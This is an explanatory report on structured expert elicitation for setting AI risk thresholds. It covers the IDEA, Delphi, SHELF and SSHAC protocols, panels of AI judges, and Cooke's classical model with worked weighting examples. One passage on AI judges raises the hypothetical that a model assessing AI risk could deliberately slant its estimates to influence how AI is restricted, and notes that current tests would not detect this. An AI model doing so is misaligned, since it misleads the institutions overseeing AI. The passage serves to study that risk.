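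A briefing can also bias the answers. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. To limit this effect, called anchoring, the institute should keep the developer's own risk estimate and any proposed threshold out of the file. It can't leave out every number, though, because judges need to know how often attacks succeed without AI to estimate how much AI helps. They will lean towards that figure too.

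### Low, high, best, then confidence

People usually give ranges that are too narrow, especially if they settle on a best guess first and then add a little on each side. Under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a judge instead gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally says how confident she is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Starting with the extremes makes her think of reasons for a low and a high answer before she commits to a best guess.

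The confidence question comes last because most people find it hard to produce a 90% range on request, and easier to rate a range they have already chosen. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested this format in 2010 in three small studies of health specialists and ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. The judges were still overconfident, but two of the studies suggested that judges do worse when the organisers fix the confidence level in advance.

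Each judge chooses her own confidence level, so the organisers convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose a judge expects a model to add 8 percentage points to novices' success, with a range of 4 to 16, and is 50% confident in that range. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/50, or 1.6. The low end becomes 8 − 4 × 1.6 = 1.6 points, and the high end becomes 8 + 8 × 1.6 = 20.8. This is a rule of thumb and can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of attackers, so the judge should see the converted range and correct it if it looks wrong.

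### Answering alone, talking, answering again

Judges should give their first answers privately. Otherwise the first or most senior person to speak anchors everyone else's answers, and the panel loses some of the independence that makes averaging useful.

The organisers then show everyone the answers without names and ask for the reasons behind them. The discussion is meant to uncover misread questions and share evidence, so nobody has to agree at the end. The facilitator can ask for the reasons for the highest and lowest answers first, because the judges who gave them may know something the others don't. Everyone then answers again in private, which makes it easier to change an answer without embarrassment or to keep it.

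The evidence for this sequence as a whole is fairly good, but there is little evidence for its separate parts. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method, in which judges revise their answers over several anonymous rounds. Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. In a 2018 test of IDEA, Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The second answers were generally better than the first, partly because discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording.

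Exchanging reasons may matter more than exchanging numbers. The groups in Jan Lorenz's experiment didn't become more accurate when they saw only one another's estimates. But in a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live crowd of 5,180 people to answer general-knowledge questions alone and then discuss them in groups of five. The average of the answers that just four groups agreed on was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first answers. All these tests used questions whose answers the researchers knew or soon learned, and nobody has been able to run one on the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe.

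The organisers should record both rounds of answers, the reasons for them, and what made people change their minds, because people can misremember their earlier judgments. When Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, many later overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A written record also lets the institute see which estimates to revisit when a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

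### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and SSHAC

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s. The judges in a classic Delphi study never meet, so they aren't influenced by one another's status, but misunderstandings are slow to clear up. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. IDEA is a modified Delphi with a live discussion between two private rounds.

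The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, instead aims for a single probability distribution that the group agrees on. The judges first write down their own quantiles, and a facilitator plots them as curves. The group then discusses the differences and agrees on the distribution that a rational and impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. A 2021 comparison by Cameron Williams and colleagues found that SHELF scored better than two ways of averaging the same experts' judgments, but it was based on only one clinical trial. A persuasive judge also has more influence over an agreed answer than over an average of private ones.

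| Protocol | How the judges interact | What the organisers get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They read anonymous answers and reasons between rounds | Separate final answers | Slow, and judges may drift to the middle without good reason |
| IDEA | They answer alone, discuss, then answer alone again | An average of the second answers | Depends on a skilled facilitator |
| SHELF | They answer alone, then agree on a distribution | One distribution for the group | Lasting disagreement is hard to see in the result |
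| SSHAC | Some argue for rival models, others weigh all the models | A distribution covering the defensible scientific views | Expensive, and the largest studies take years |

IDEA is the sensible default for setting a capability threshold. It works online, takes weeks or a few months, and keeps the judges' disagreement visible. SHELF suits a single crucial quantity when a handful of specialists can meet to discuss it. SSHAC, which comes from the nuclear industry, is too expensive for routine use, but its history shows that two panels can disagree.

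### The rival earthquake studies

In the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare and records are short. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced estimates for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, produced its own. Both questioned panels of respected specialists. According to the NRC, individual experts within each study differed significantly, and so did the two studies' mean hazard estimates.

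The medians were much closer than the means. Much of the gap between the means came from one specialist on the Livermore panel, whose model of ground motion predicted far stronger shaking than his colleagues' models. A single extremely high answer raises the mean but hardly moves the median, as with the five panel members' risk tolerances. Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, and the gap shrank.

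The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the power companies' institute then sponsored a committee of seven, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to recommend how such studies should use experts. The committee deliberated for four years before reporting in April 1997 (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009, *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*). In its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), it concluded that many of the worst pitfalls were procedural rather than scientific. The way organisers question experts and combine their answers can change the result as much as the geology does.

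The committee's remedy was to change the panel's goal. A SSHAC study tries to represent the centre, body and range of views that the informed technical community would hold, rather than average the participants' personal opinions. These are the views that specialists in general would have if they had all seen the same data and heard the same arguments. Experts therefore take separate roles: proponents argue for a particular model, evaluators must weigh every credible model, including their own, and reviewers follow the work from the start. The guidelines define four levels of study, from Level 1, where a small team reviews the literature, to Level 4, where a whole panel of evaluators works through the evidence in a series of workshops.

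Later guidance uses the phrase "technically defensible interpretations" instead, because the idea of a hypothetical community had confused people. The NRC has kept the process, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues) describes its current form.

An institute could easily borrow the separate roles, so that a developer's scientist presents the company's case as a proponent without also sitting as an evaluator. The aim of representing a community is more doubtful for AI. It makes two panels more likely to agree, but the community itself can be wrong, as biosecurity specialists were about when AI would match top virologists.

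### Nine specialists and one ransomware gang

SaferAI used IDEA in one of the first attempts to turn AI test scores into estimates of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method, in which judges estimate how much AI changes each step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

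Only one of the nine scenarios went to a human panel. In it, criminals break into a small company, steal its data, lock its files and demand a ransom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers used past data to draw up figures for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. Starting from those figures, the judges estimated how AI would change the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack.

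The researchers tied each estimate to a test result. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws, and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. The specialists typically estimated the chance that a step would succeed if a given task was the hardest the attackers' AI could do. Each specialist gave 50 sets of answers, covering ten quantities with five tasks for each, and every set included a best guess, a range, a confidence level and reasons. Superforecasters then ran an online workshop, and the specialists answered everything again.

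The specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities grew as the tasks got harder, while their disagreement over probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attacks has no upper limit. But the harder tasks also described AI that nobody had seen yet, so the specialists had little evidence for predicting how criminals would respond to it.

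Murray and colleagues also checked whether judges whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some judges were apparently as confident when they disagreed with everyone as when they didn't. There were also plain mistakes. One specialist gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

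Wide, lopsided ranges make the meaning of "best guess" important. Murray and colleagues treated it as the most likely value, because research suggests that this is what people tend to report. For quantities without a natural upper limit, they fitted a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose a judge thinks 50 gangs is most likely, with limits of 10 and 500. The mean is (10 + 4 × 50 + 500) / 6, or about 118, more than twice her best guess. An institute that planned for 50 gangs would be planning for fewer than she expects on average. The instructions should therefore say whether judges are to give the most likely number or the mean.

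The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and that seems right. Nine volunteers are a small panel, no data exist to check the link between solving a puzzle and collecting a ransom, and two tests of technical hacking measure little of skills such as deceiving employees. The study is more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. An institute setting a cyber threshold would do well to spend its money on intelligence about how many gangs there are and how often they attack, since its specialists will probably disagree most about those figures.

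### Ranking 24 risks

A much larger panel shows how much the results of a Delphi study depend on its questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw charts of the others' answers and their anonymous reasons. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

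The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no extra precautions. The highest were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

These numbers are far higher than the 0.3% that specialists gave for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, but the questions were very different. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion and killed fewer than 2,000 people. One expert might therefore have had mass death in mind and another very large losses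 from fraud, and the percentages don't show which. The scale also had no place for a loss of $50 billion, because "severe" losses ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion.

Several of the risks also overlap. For example, AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could come under either of the top two. The experts were specialists in AI risk without a scored forecasting record, and some had nominated themselves, so they may worry more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of this and describe the percentages as a summary of the experts' beliefs. The question could be read in several ways, and three careful rounds couldn't fix that. An institute can use the ranking to decide which dangers need a threshold, but it would have to ask narrower questions to set one.

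### AI models on the panel

Human panels are slow, and few people know both a hazard and AI well. Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop for 22 experts, which they describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Some of the experts distrusted AI judges as new and unproven, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether AI judges work, mainly because qualified people are scarce.

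SaferAI had no human panel for its other eight scenarios, so it had already used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary specialists, and one real specialist checked the results for implausible values. The simulated panel also answered the human panel's ransomware questions, so the two can be compared. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% off. Its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound in the risk model, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

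The simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and their ranges were narrower, especially for the most capable AI. They sometimes expected less help from an AI that could do a harder task, even though their instructions said this AI could also do all the easier ones. A second round didn't noticeably improve their answers.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated panel's answers implied that attacks were less harmful with the AI of 2025 than with no AI. Part of this came from an argument that the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and narrow ranges probably caused the rest. If a judge keeps 50 gangs as the most likely number but narrows the limits from 10 and 500 to 25 and 75, the mean falls from 118 to 50.

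Lorenz and Fritz built a fuller imitation of Delphi, with AI models as the panellists and as the mediator who summarises each round. They first tested it on questions with known answers. The panel saw how well various AI agents had done on a hacking test and estimated the score of an agent the researchers had left out. Panels made from GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average score. But the panellists' "plausible" ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. An institute could reasonably use such a panel's central estimate and ignore its ranges.

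Lorenz and Fritz then put SaferAI's ransomware questions to their panels. The answers again resembled the humans' on probabilities and diverged on counts. They also differed on the size of the ransom, and the AI panellists' written reasoning showed why. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. Most of the AI panellists multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. This is a good reason to test every question on AI models before giving it to people, since the models are cheap to run and write down how they understood it.

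An institute that uses AI judges should take them from several companies. In the first round, different personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

### How good AI forecasters have become

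Forecasting tournaments give a better idea of AI models' general skill, because the answers arrive within months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test for comparing the two.

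Choosing the bots by skill made a large difference. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals. Individually, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

The tie is a strong reason to include AI models on a panel that forecasts events. It is weaker evidence about threshold questions, which often concern situations that may never arise, such as an attack by people with unrestricted access to a model nobody has released. SaferAI's simulated panel and the people it imitated differed most on questions like these. But both AI panel studies used 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

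### Systems judging systems like themselves

Making AI judges more skilled wouldn't solve a problem that Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. An AI judge is built with the same kind of technology as the system whose danger it is estimating. If developers' training methods leave models blind to some way of causing harm, the judge may miss it too. A capable model might also recognise that its answer will affect how people restrict AI, and slant the answer accordingly.

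In comparisons with human panels, the models' risk estimates were not consistently higher or lower. SaferAI's simulated specialists gave lower estimates than the humans. Lorenz and Fritz reran an earlier SaferAI study of the chance that criminals could develop malware with an AI's help, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans. GPT-5.1 differed from one of the two human panels by only 5 percentage points on average, while the two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. But none of this work was designed to detect a model deliberately slanting its answers, and a model that did so only when the stakes were high would pass a test on hacking scores.

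Hiding the name of the system under assessment, as a safeguard against bias, can make judges' estimates less accurate. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, their panels' estimates on two of the three tests became negatively correlated with the true scores. Most of the panels' skill had come from prior knowledge of which AI models are good. A more practical check for bias is to describe the same system to several AI judges, tell some that it is their own developer's and others that it is a rival's, and compare the answers. The institute should also keep a model off any panel that assesses it, along with other models from the same developer.

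Officials may also give less weight to a machine's estimate than to a specialist's, even if the machine is accurate, and if a company contests a threshold, people need to be able to defend it. For now, AI judges are most useful for testing questions, filling in minor quantities and repeating an elicitation when new evidence arrives. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to repeat a 2019 elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, instead of reconvening the original 22 scientists. Adding newer observations to the briefing lowered the model's median estimates by 11% to 28%. People should still answer the few questions that could move the threshold. Where an AI panel disagrees with them by a factor of ten, the institute should find out why before it uses either number.

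## Scoring judges on questions with known answers

Judges often still disagree after the second round, so the institute has to decide how much each answer should count. Reputation is a poor guide. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched their years of experience and publication records, but not their performance. The institute can instead test the judges, using a method that Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Researchers have since used the method, now called the classical model, on questions about volcanoes, ice sheets, food poisoning and invasive fish.

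Under the classical model, judges answer seed questions as well as the questions the institute cares about. A seed question comes from the judges' own field, and the organisers know the answer or soon will. Each judge's weight on the real questions depends on how well she did on the seed questions.

### Counting where the truth falls

For each seed question, a judge gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5% quantile, between the 5% and 50% quantiles, between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and above the 95% quantile. If she is well calibrated, the true answer falls into these bins with probabilities p = 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. After N questions, the organisers count the true answers in each bin and divide by N to get the observed shares, s.

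Over ten questions, even a well-calibrated judge should expect one true answer to fall outside her 90% ranges, and with bad luck more will. Colson and Cooke calculate a 7% chance that three or more will fall outside, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more.

The calibration score applies the same reasoning to all four bins. The organisers first measure how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

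I = the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds zero. I is 0 when the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more. If the judge is well calibrated and the questions are independent, 2NI roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of three squared draws from a standard bell curve. There are three draws rather than four because the shares must add up to 1. The calibration score is the probability that a draw from this chi-squared distribution exceeds the judge's 2NI. This is the chance that a well-calibrated judge would do at least this badly through bad luck, so a high score is good.

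Suppose judge A answers ten seed questions, and her counts are 1, 4, 5 and 0. The three nonempty bins contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047 and 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.053. They add up to 0.075, so 2NI is 20 × 0.075, or 1.5. A chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 1.5 about 68% of the time, so A's calibration score is 0.68.

### Measuring how much a range narrows things down

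A judge could be well calibrated and still be useless, because her ranges are so wide that they rule out almost nothing. The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated her answers are compared with a vague background range. For most questions, the background range is the smallest interval that contains every judge's quantiles and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. For a percentage, it can simply run from 0 to 100. If r is the fraction of the background range that each bin covers, the information score for one question is

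the sum over the four bins of p × ln(p/r)

and the judge's overall score is the average over all the seed questions.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare several experts estimating a percentage. One expert gives quantiles of 30, 50 and 70, so her bins cover 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of the background range, and she scores 0.55. A second answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, and scores about 1.15. A third answers 15, 17 and 75 and also scores 1.15, despite her much wider range, because she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

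The background range depends partly on the other judges' answers, so organisers can't compare information scores between panels. Hanea and Nane recommend a logarithmic scale for quantities such as deaths, where the answers may differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

### Three judges and their weights

To weight the judges, the organisers multiply each judge's calibration score by her information score. They set this product to zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off, then divide each product by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The table shows this for judge A and two others, with a cut-off of 0.05. Its products and weights were calculated from unrounded scores.

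| Judge | Truths in the four bins | 2NI | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3.6 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

B's 90% ranges missed six of the ten true answers, although B sounds the most precise. Even without a cut-off, B would get only 0.3% of the weight. To match A's product, B would need an information score of nearly 380, while the 322 real experts plotted by Hanea and Nane scored between 0.25 and 3.81. Halving the width of a range adds only about 0.6 to the information score and tends to leave more true answers outside it.

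The same thing happens on real panels. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the scores of 11 fisheries specialists on 15 seed questions, such as the weight of walleye per square kilometre of Lake Erie. The specialist with the highest information score, 1.47, had a calibration score of 0.006, so the product was 0.008. Another specialist scored 0.86 and 0.76 on the same two measures, and the product was 0.65, about 80 times as large.

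The organisers turn each judge's quantiles into a probability distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin, then use the weights to combine the distributions for the real questions in a linear pool. Suppose that in the earlier example with a 12% limit, judge A gave the 2% estimate, B the 30% and C the 10%. Equal weights gave 14%, so the developer had to add safeguards. The weights in the table give about 5%, because B, who gave the highest estimate, has zero weight, so the developer doesn't have to add them.

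### Where to put the cut-off

With the cut-off, a judge who answers many questions can expect her best score only if she states the quantiles she believes. The theory doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to choose it. The organisers can fix a level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every judge keeps some weight. They can also try every possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the combined panel, scored as if it were another judge, the highest product on the seed questions.

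Searching for the best cut-off usually leaves only one or two judges with any weight. In the carp study, one specialist got all the weight, even though two others had slightly higher products, because the cut-off depends on calibration alone. Cooke points out that a judge without weight isn't necessarily bad, since others may already have supplied the same information. That judge's reasons also stay in the record. But a developer or a worried public might find it hard to accept a threshold based on one person's numbers, so a fixed cut-off, announced before anyone answers, is a better choice for an institute.

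The institute should also decide beforehand what to do if no judge passes. Colson and Cooke examined 33 panels from 2006 to 2015 and found that only 87 of about 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. About a third of the experts scored below 0.0001, and in about a fifth of the panels nobody scored above 0.05. When all the judges are badly calibrated, Hanea and Nane recommend weighting them equally rather than giving all the weight to the least badly calibrated one.

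### What ten questions can show

Ten questions are enough to tell A from B, but not A from C. If one of the two true answers below C's 5% quantile had been slightly higher, just above that quantile, her counts would be 1, 4, 4 and 1, the best possible result with ten questions. Her calibration score would jump from 0.31 to 0.83, and she would get 59% of the weight and A 41%.

Hanea and Nane illustrate the problem with two imaginary experts who give identical 90% ranges. One also gets four medians exactly right. She scores 0.39 and her colleague scores 0.83, because an exact hit is counted in the bin below the median, which leaves too few true values above it. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring small differences. The classical model instead makes weights proportional to the score. An institute could follow the advice by giving equal weight to everyone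 above the cut-off, so A and C would get half each.

Adding seed questions improves the scoring only slowly. A well-calibrated judge should have 5% of the true answers in each outer bin. With ten questions that is half an answer, and she needs at least 20 to match the expected shares exactly. Organisers have traditionally used eight to ten. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 real questions. Serious overconfidence can go undetected even with 30. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts whose 90% ranges were only 65% as wide as they should have been. With 30 independent questions, 65% of these experts scored below 0.05, so about a third would have passed a test with that cutoff.

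AI judges can answer many more questions than people, who get tired. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weighting to a panel of AI models on a broad test of academic knowledge. Increasing the seed questions from five to fifty per subject raised the panel's accuracy from 85.85% to 87.42%. Seed questions for AI judges have to be newer than the models' training data, or a high score may only show that a model has seen the answers.

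### Writing good seed questions

The best seed questions are about facts in the judges' own subject that nobody knows yet. Hanea and Nane give the example of vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish a month after the judges answer. Past facts from the same subject and future facts from a neighbouring one are the next best choice, and past facts from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Judges may be able to find existing answers online, so a facilitator should be present while they answer questions about past facts.

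Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how they will do in their own field. A good seed question requires the same kind of reasoning as the real question, with several sources of uncertainty to weigh. For a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts estimated the previous years' fish catches and spending on sport fishing before the government had published the figures. The real questions were about the same quantities in 2025, and about what they would have been if ships had never brought in the invasive species. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

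The seed questions should also have the same format as the real questions. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Quantiles work poorly for small counts. If a judge expects one success among ten novices, the only lower whole number is zero, so it is better to ask for the percentage who would succeed in a large group.

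A panel on biological thresholds may include virologists, AI specialists and forecasters. If most of the seed questions are about AI tests, the virologists' judgments will get less weight on questions about laboratories, where the institute needs them most. Hanea and Nane suggest a balanced set of seed questions or, if there is enough money, separate panels with their own questions. Specialists should help write the seed questions, but those who do can't serve as judges. The institute should publish all the questions afterwards, because people who don't think the seed questions are relevant will have good reason to reject the weights.

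### Where an AI institute could find them

AI produces a steady supply of measurements, so seed questions are easier to find than they are for many other hazards.

| Source | Possible seed question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation results | What percentage of these hacking tasks did an unreleased model complete? | The developer's staff may know the answer |
| Uplift trials under way | What percentage of novices using the model will grow healthy cells by week eight? | Answers from one trial tend to rise and fall together |
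| Dated benchmark scores | What will the highest published score on this test be on 30 June? | A score doesn't show what people can do with the model |
| Incident counts | How many AI-assisted break-ins will the national cyber agency record next quarter? | The count depends on what victims report |

Safety institutes hold unpublished results from testing models before release. Hacking tests would be a natural choice for a cyber threshold, and Lorenz and Fritz name CyberGym and the two tests that SaferAI used in its ransomware study. Judges from a model's developer would have to skip questions about its results or answer questions about a rival's model instead.

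Uplift trials match the thresholds most closely. One trial can supply several questions, because the organisers can ask about each laboratory step and about the groups with and without AI. The judges must not have seen the trial's results, and laboratory trials are slow and rare. The institute could run small trials for this purpose.

The institute may not have to write its own questions about benchmark scores. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute could reuse the panel's dated questions and compare its own judges with a larger group. It should also score a simple continuation of the trend as if it were a judge, because a specialist who can't beat the trend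 line on these questions has shown little special insight into AI progress.

Incident counts are the messiest source of questions, but only they test judges on how often people try to do harm and succeed. Each question has to name the agency, the period and the definition of an incident.

### When all the answers move together

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but questions about AI often aren't. If a new model is much stronger than a judge expected, the true scores on ten different tests may all be above her 95% quantiles, and the formula would count that one mistake as ten.

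Calleo simulated this problem with well-calibrated experts, of whom only about 5% should score below 0.05. When the seed questions shared a strong common influence, 14% of the experts scored below 0.05 with ten questions and 68% with a hundred, so adding more questions of this kind made the scores less fair. If every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

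He also examined three real panels on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, whose seed questions covered the same quantities in different regions and years. Their 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. These figures depend on how he modelled the relationship between questions, and other reasonable assumptions gave about 8 to 15.

Calleo's simplest correction replaces N in 2NI with the equivalent number of independent questions. If the ten seeds in the three-judge example were equivalent to only five independent questions, B's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.057, just above the cut-off, because the same answers would be weaker evidence against B. The weights would become 0.50 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.43 for C. In Calleo's simulations, the corrections made the scores fairer to individual experts without making the weighted panel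 more accurate.

It is better to avoid the problem when choosing the questions. A set of 20 seeds might include five from each source in the table and cover biology, cybersecurity and several developers' models. Then one release that surprises everybody affects only a few answers.

### The nearest AI precedent

Nobody appears to have set an AI threshold with the classical model. Murray and colleagues included simple calibration exercises in SaferAI's method, but as training for the specialists. The closest precedent is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey about the Active Site trial, which selected the best-scoring respondents and examined their views on a much larger risk.

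Parry and colleagues ranked the 77 respondents on 12 questions about the trial whose answers were by then known. They used s-scores, which reward quantile forecasts for being both accurate and informative. The top fifth included ten of the 30 superforecasters, five of the 30 biosecurity experts and none of the 17 virologists. In effect, these 15 people got equal weights and everyone else got zero.

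The top group's median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 respondents. The top group's median fell to 0.10% after the respondents learned the trial's results.

Selecting the best scorers therefore cut the estimate by about 40%, enough to matter if an institute had set its threshold at 0.2%. But the selected judges still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold difference. Parry and colleagues call the choice of the top fifth arbitrary, although they tried other cut-offs. All 12 questions also came from one trial in which low guesses did well, so the selection may have favoured people who give low estimates of everything, including outbreaks.

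Cooke would also object that narrow ranges can make up for missing the true value, which is his criticism of a related scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score. In one of his examples, a forecaster whose distribution rules out 60% of the actual results gets the same expected score as one whose distribution rules out 30%. The classical model penalises this kind of overconfidence much more heavily, as B's weight shows.

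### Does the skill carry over to catastrophes?

Weighting judges by their seed scores makes sense only if skill on the seeds carries over to the real questions. There is good evidence that, on questions of the same kind, the differences between judges are more than luck. Cooke took 58 expert panels and shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a random mix of real experts' answers. If the differences were luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In most panels, the experts differed more than shuffling could explain, though Cooke estimates that luck could account for the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the panels.

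Questions about AI-assisted catastrophe are different because there is little empirical evidence on which to base estimates, as Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Lohn recommends adding ways of describing uncertainty that don't use probabilities. Even a single step in an attack may be too unlike the questions forecasters have practised on. Jackson and colleagues say it is still an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Forecasting benchmarks haven't yet covered such technical questions.

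Seed questions also can't test very small probabilities directly. The outer bins check whether events that a judge considers 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. To check an estimate of 0.3%, an institute would need something like 1,000 independent questions about events that unlikely. If the estimate were right, about three of the events would happen, with a 5% chance that none did. With 20 questions, probably none would happen whether the true probability was 0.3% or 0.03%, so the institute couldn't tell whether a judge who said 0.3% should have said 0.03%.

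The most direct test so far is the 2022 tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks. This is only limited evidence that forecasting skill doesn't carry over to long-term questions. If the true risk is near the middle of the participants' estimates, skilled forecasters would approach it from both sides, and the correlation would be zero even if their skill carried over perfectly. But the result gives an institute no reason to think that weighting judges by short-term accuracy would improve its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

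The objection is strong for the final probability of disaster and much weaker for some of the estimates that go into it. In the earlier biological example, uplift trials can supply close seeds for novices' success, so weights based on them are reasonable there. For the number of serious attempts a year, counts of lesser crimes are a rougher guide, so the institute should report the result with and without the weights. There are no close seeds for the share of completed weapons that lead to a mass attack, so the institute should weight the judges equally on that question and carry the full range of their answers through the calculation.

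## Whether weighting by past accuracy beats counting everyone equally

In the three-judge example, equal weights put the risk at 14%, above the institute's 12% limit, while weights based on seed scores put it at about 5%. Nobody can check which figure is closer to the truth, because the danger hasn't happened. But researchers can compare the two schemes on seed questions, and have done so for dozens of expert panels.

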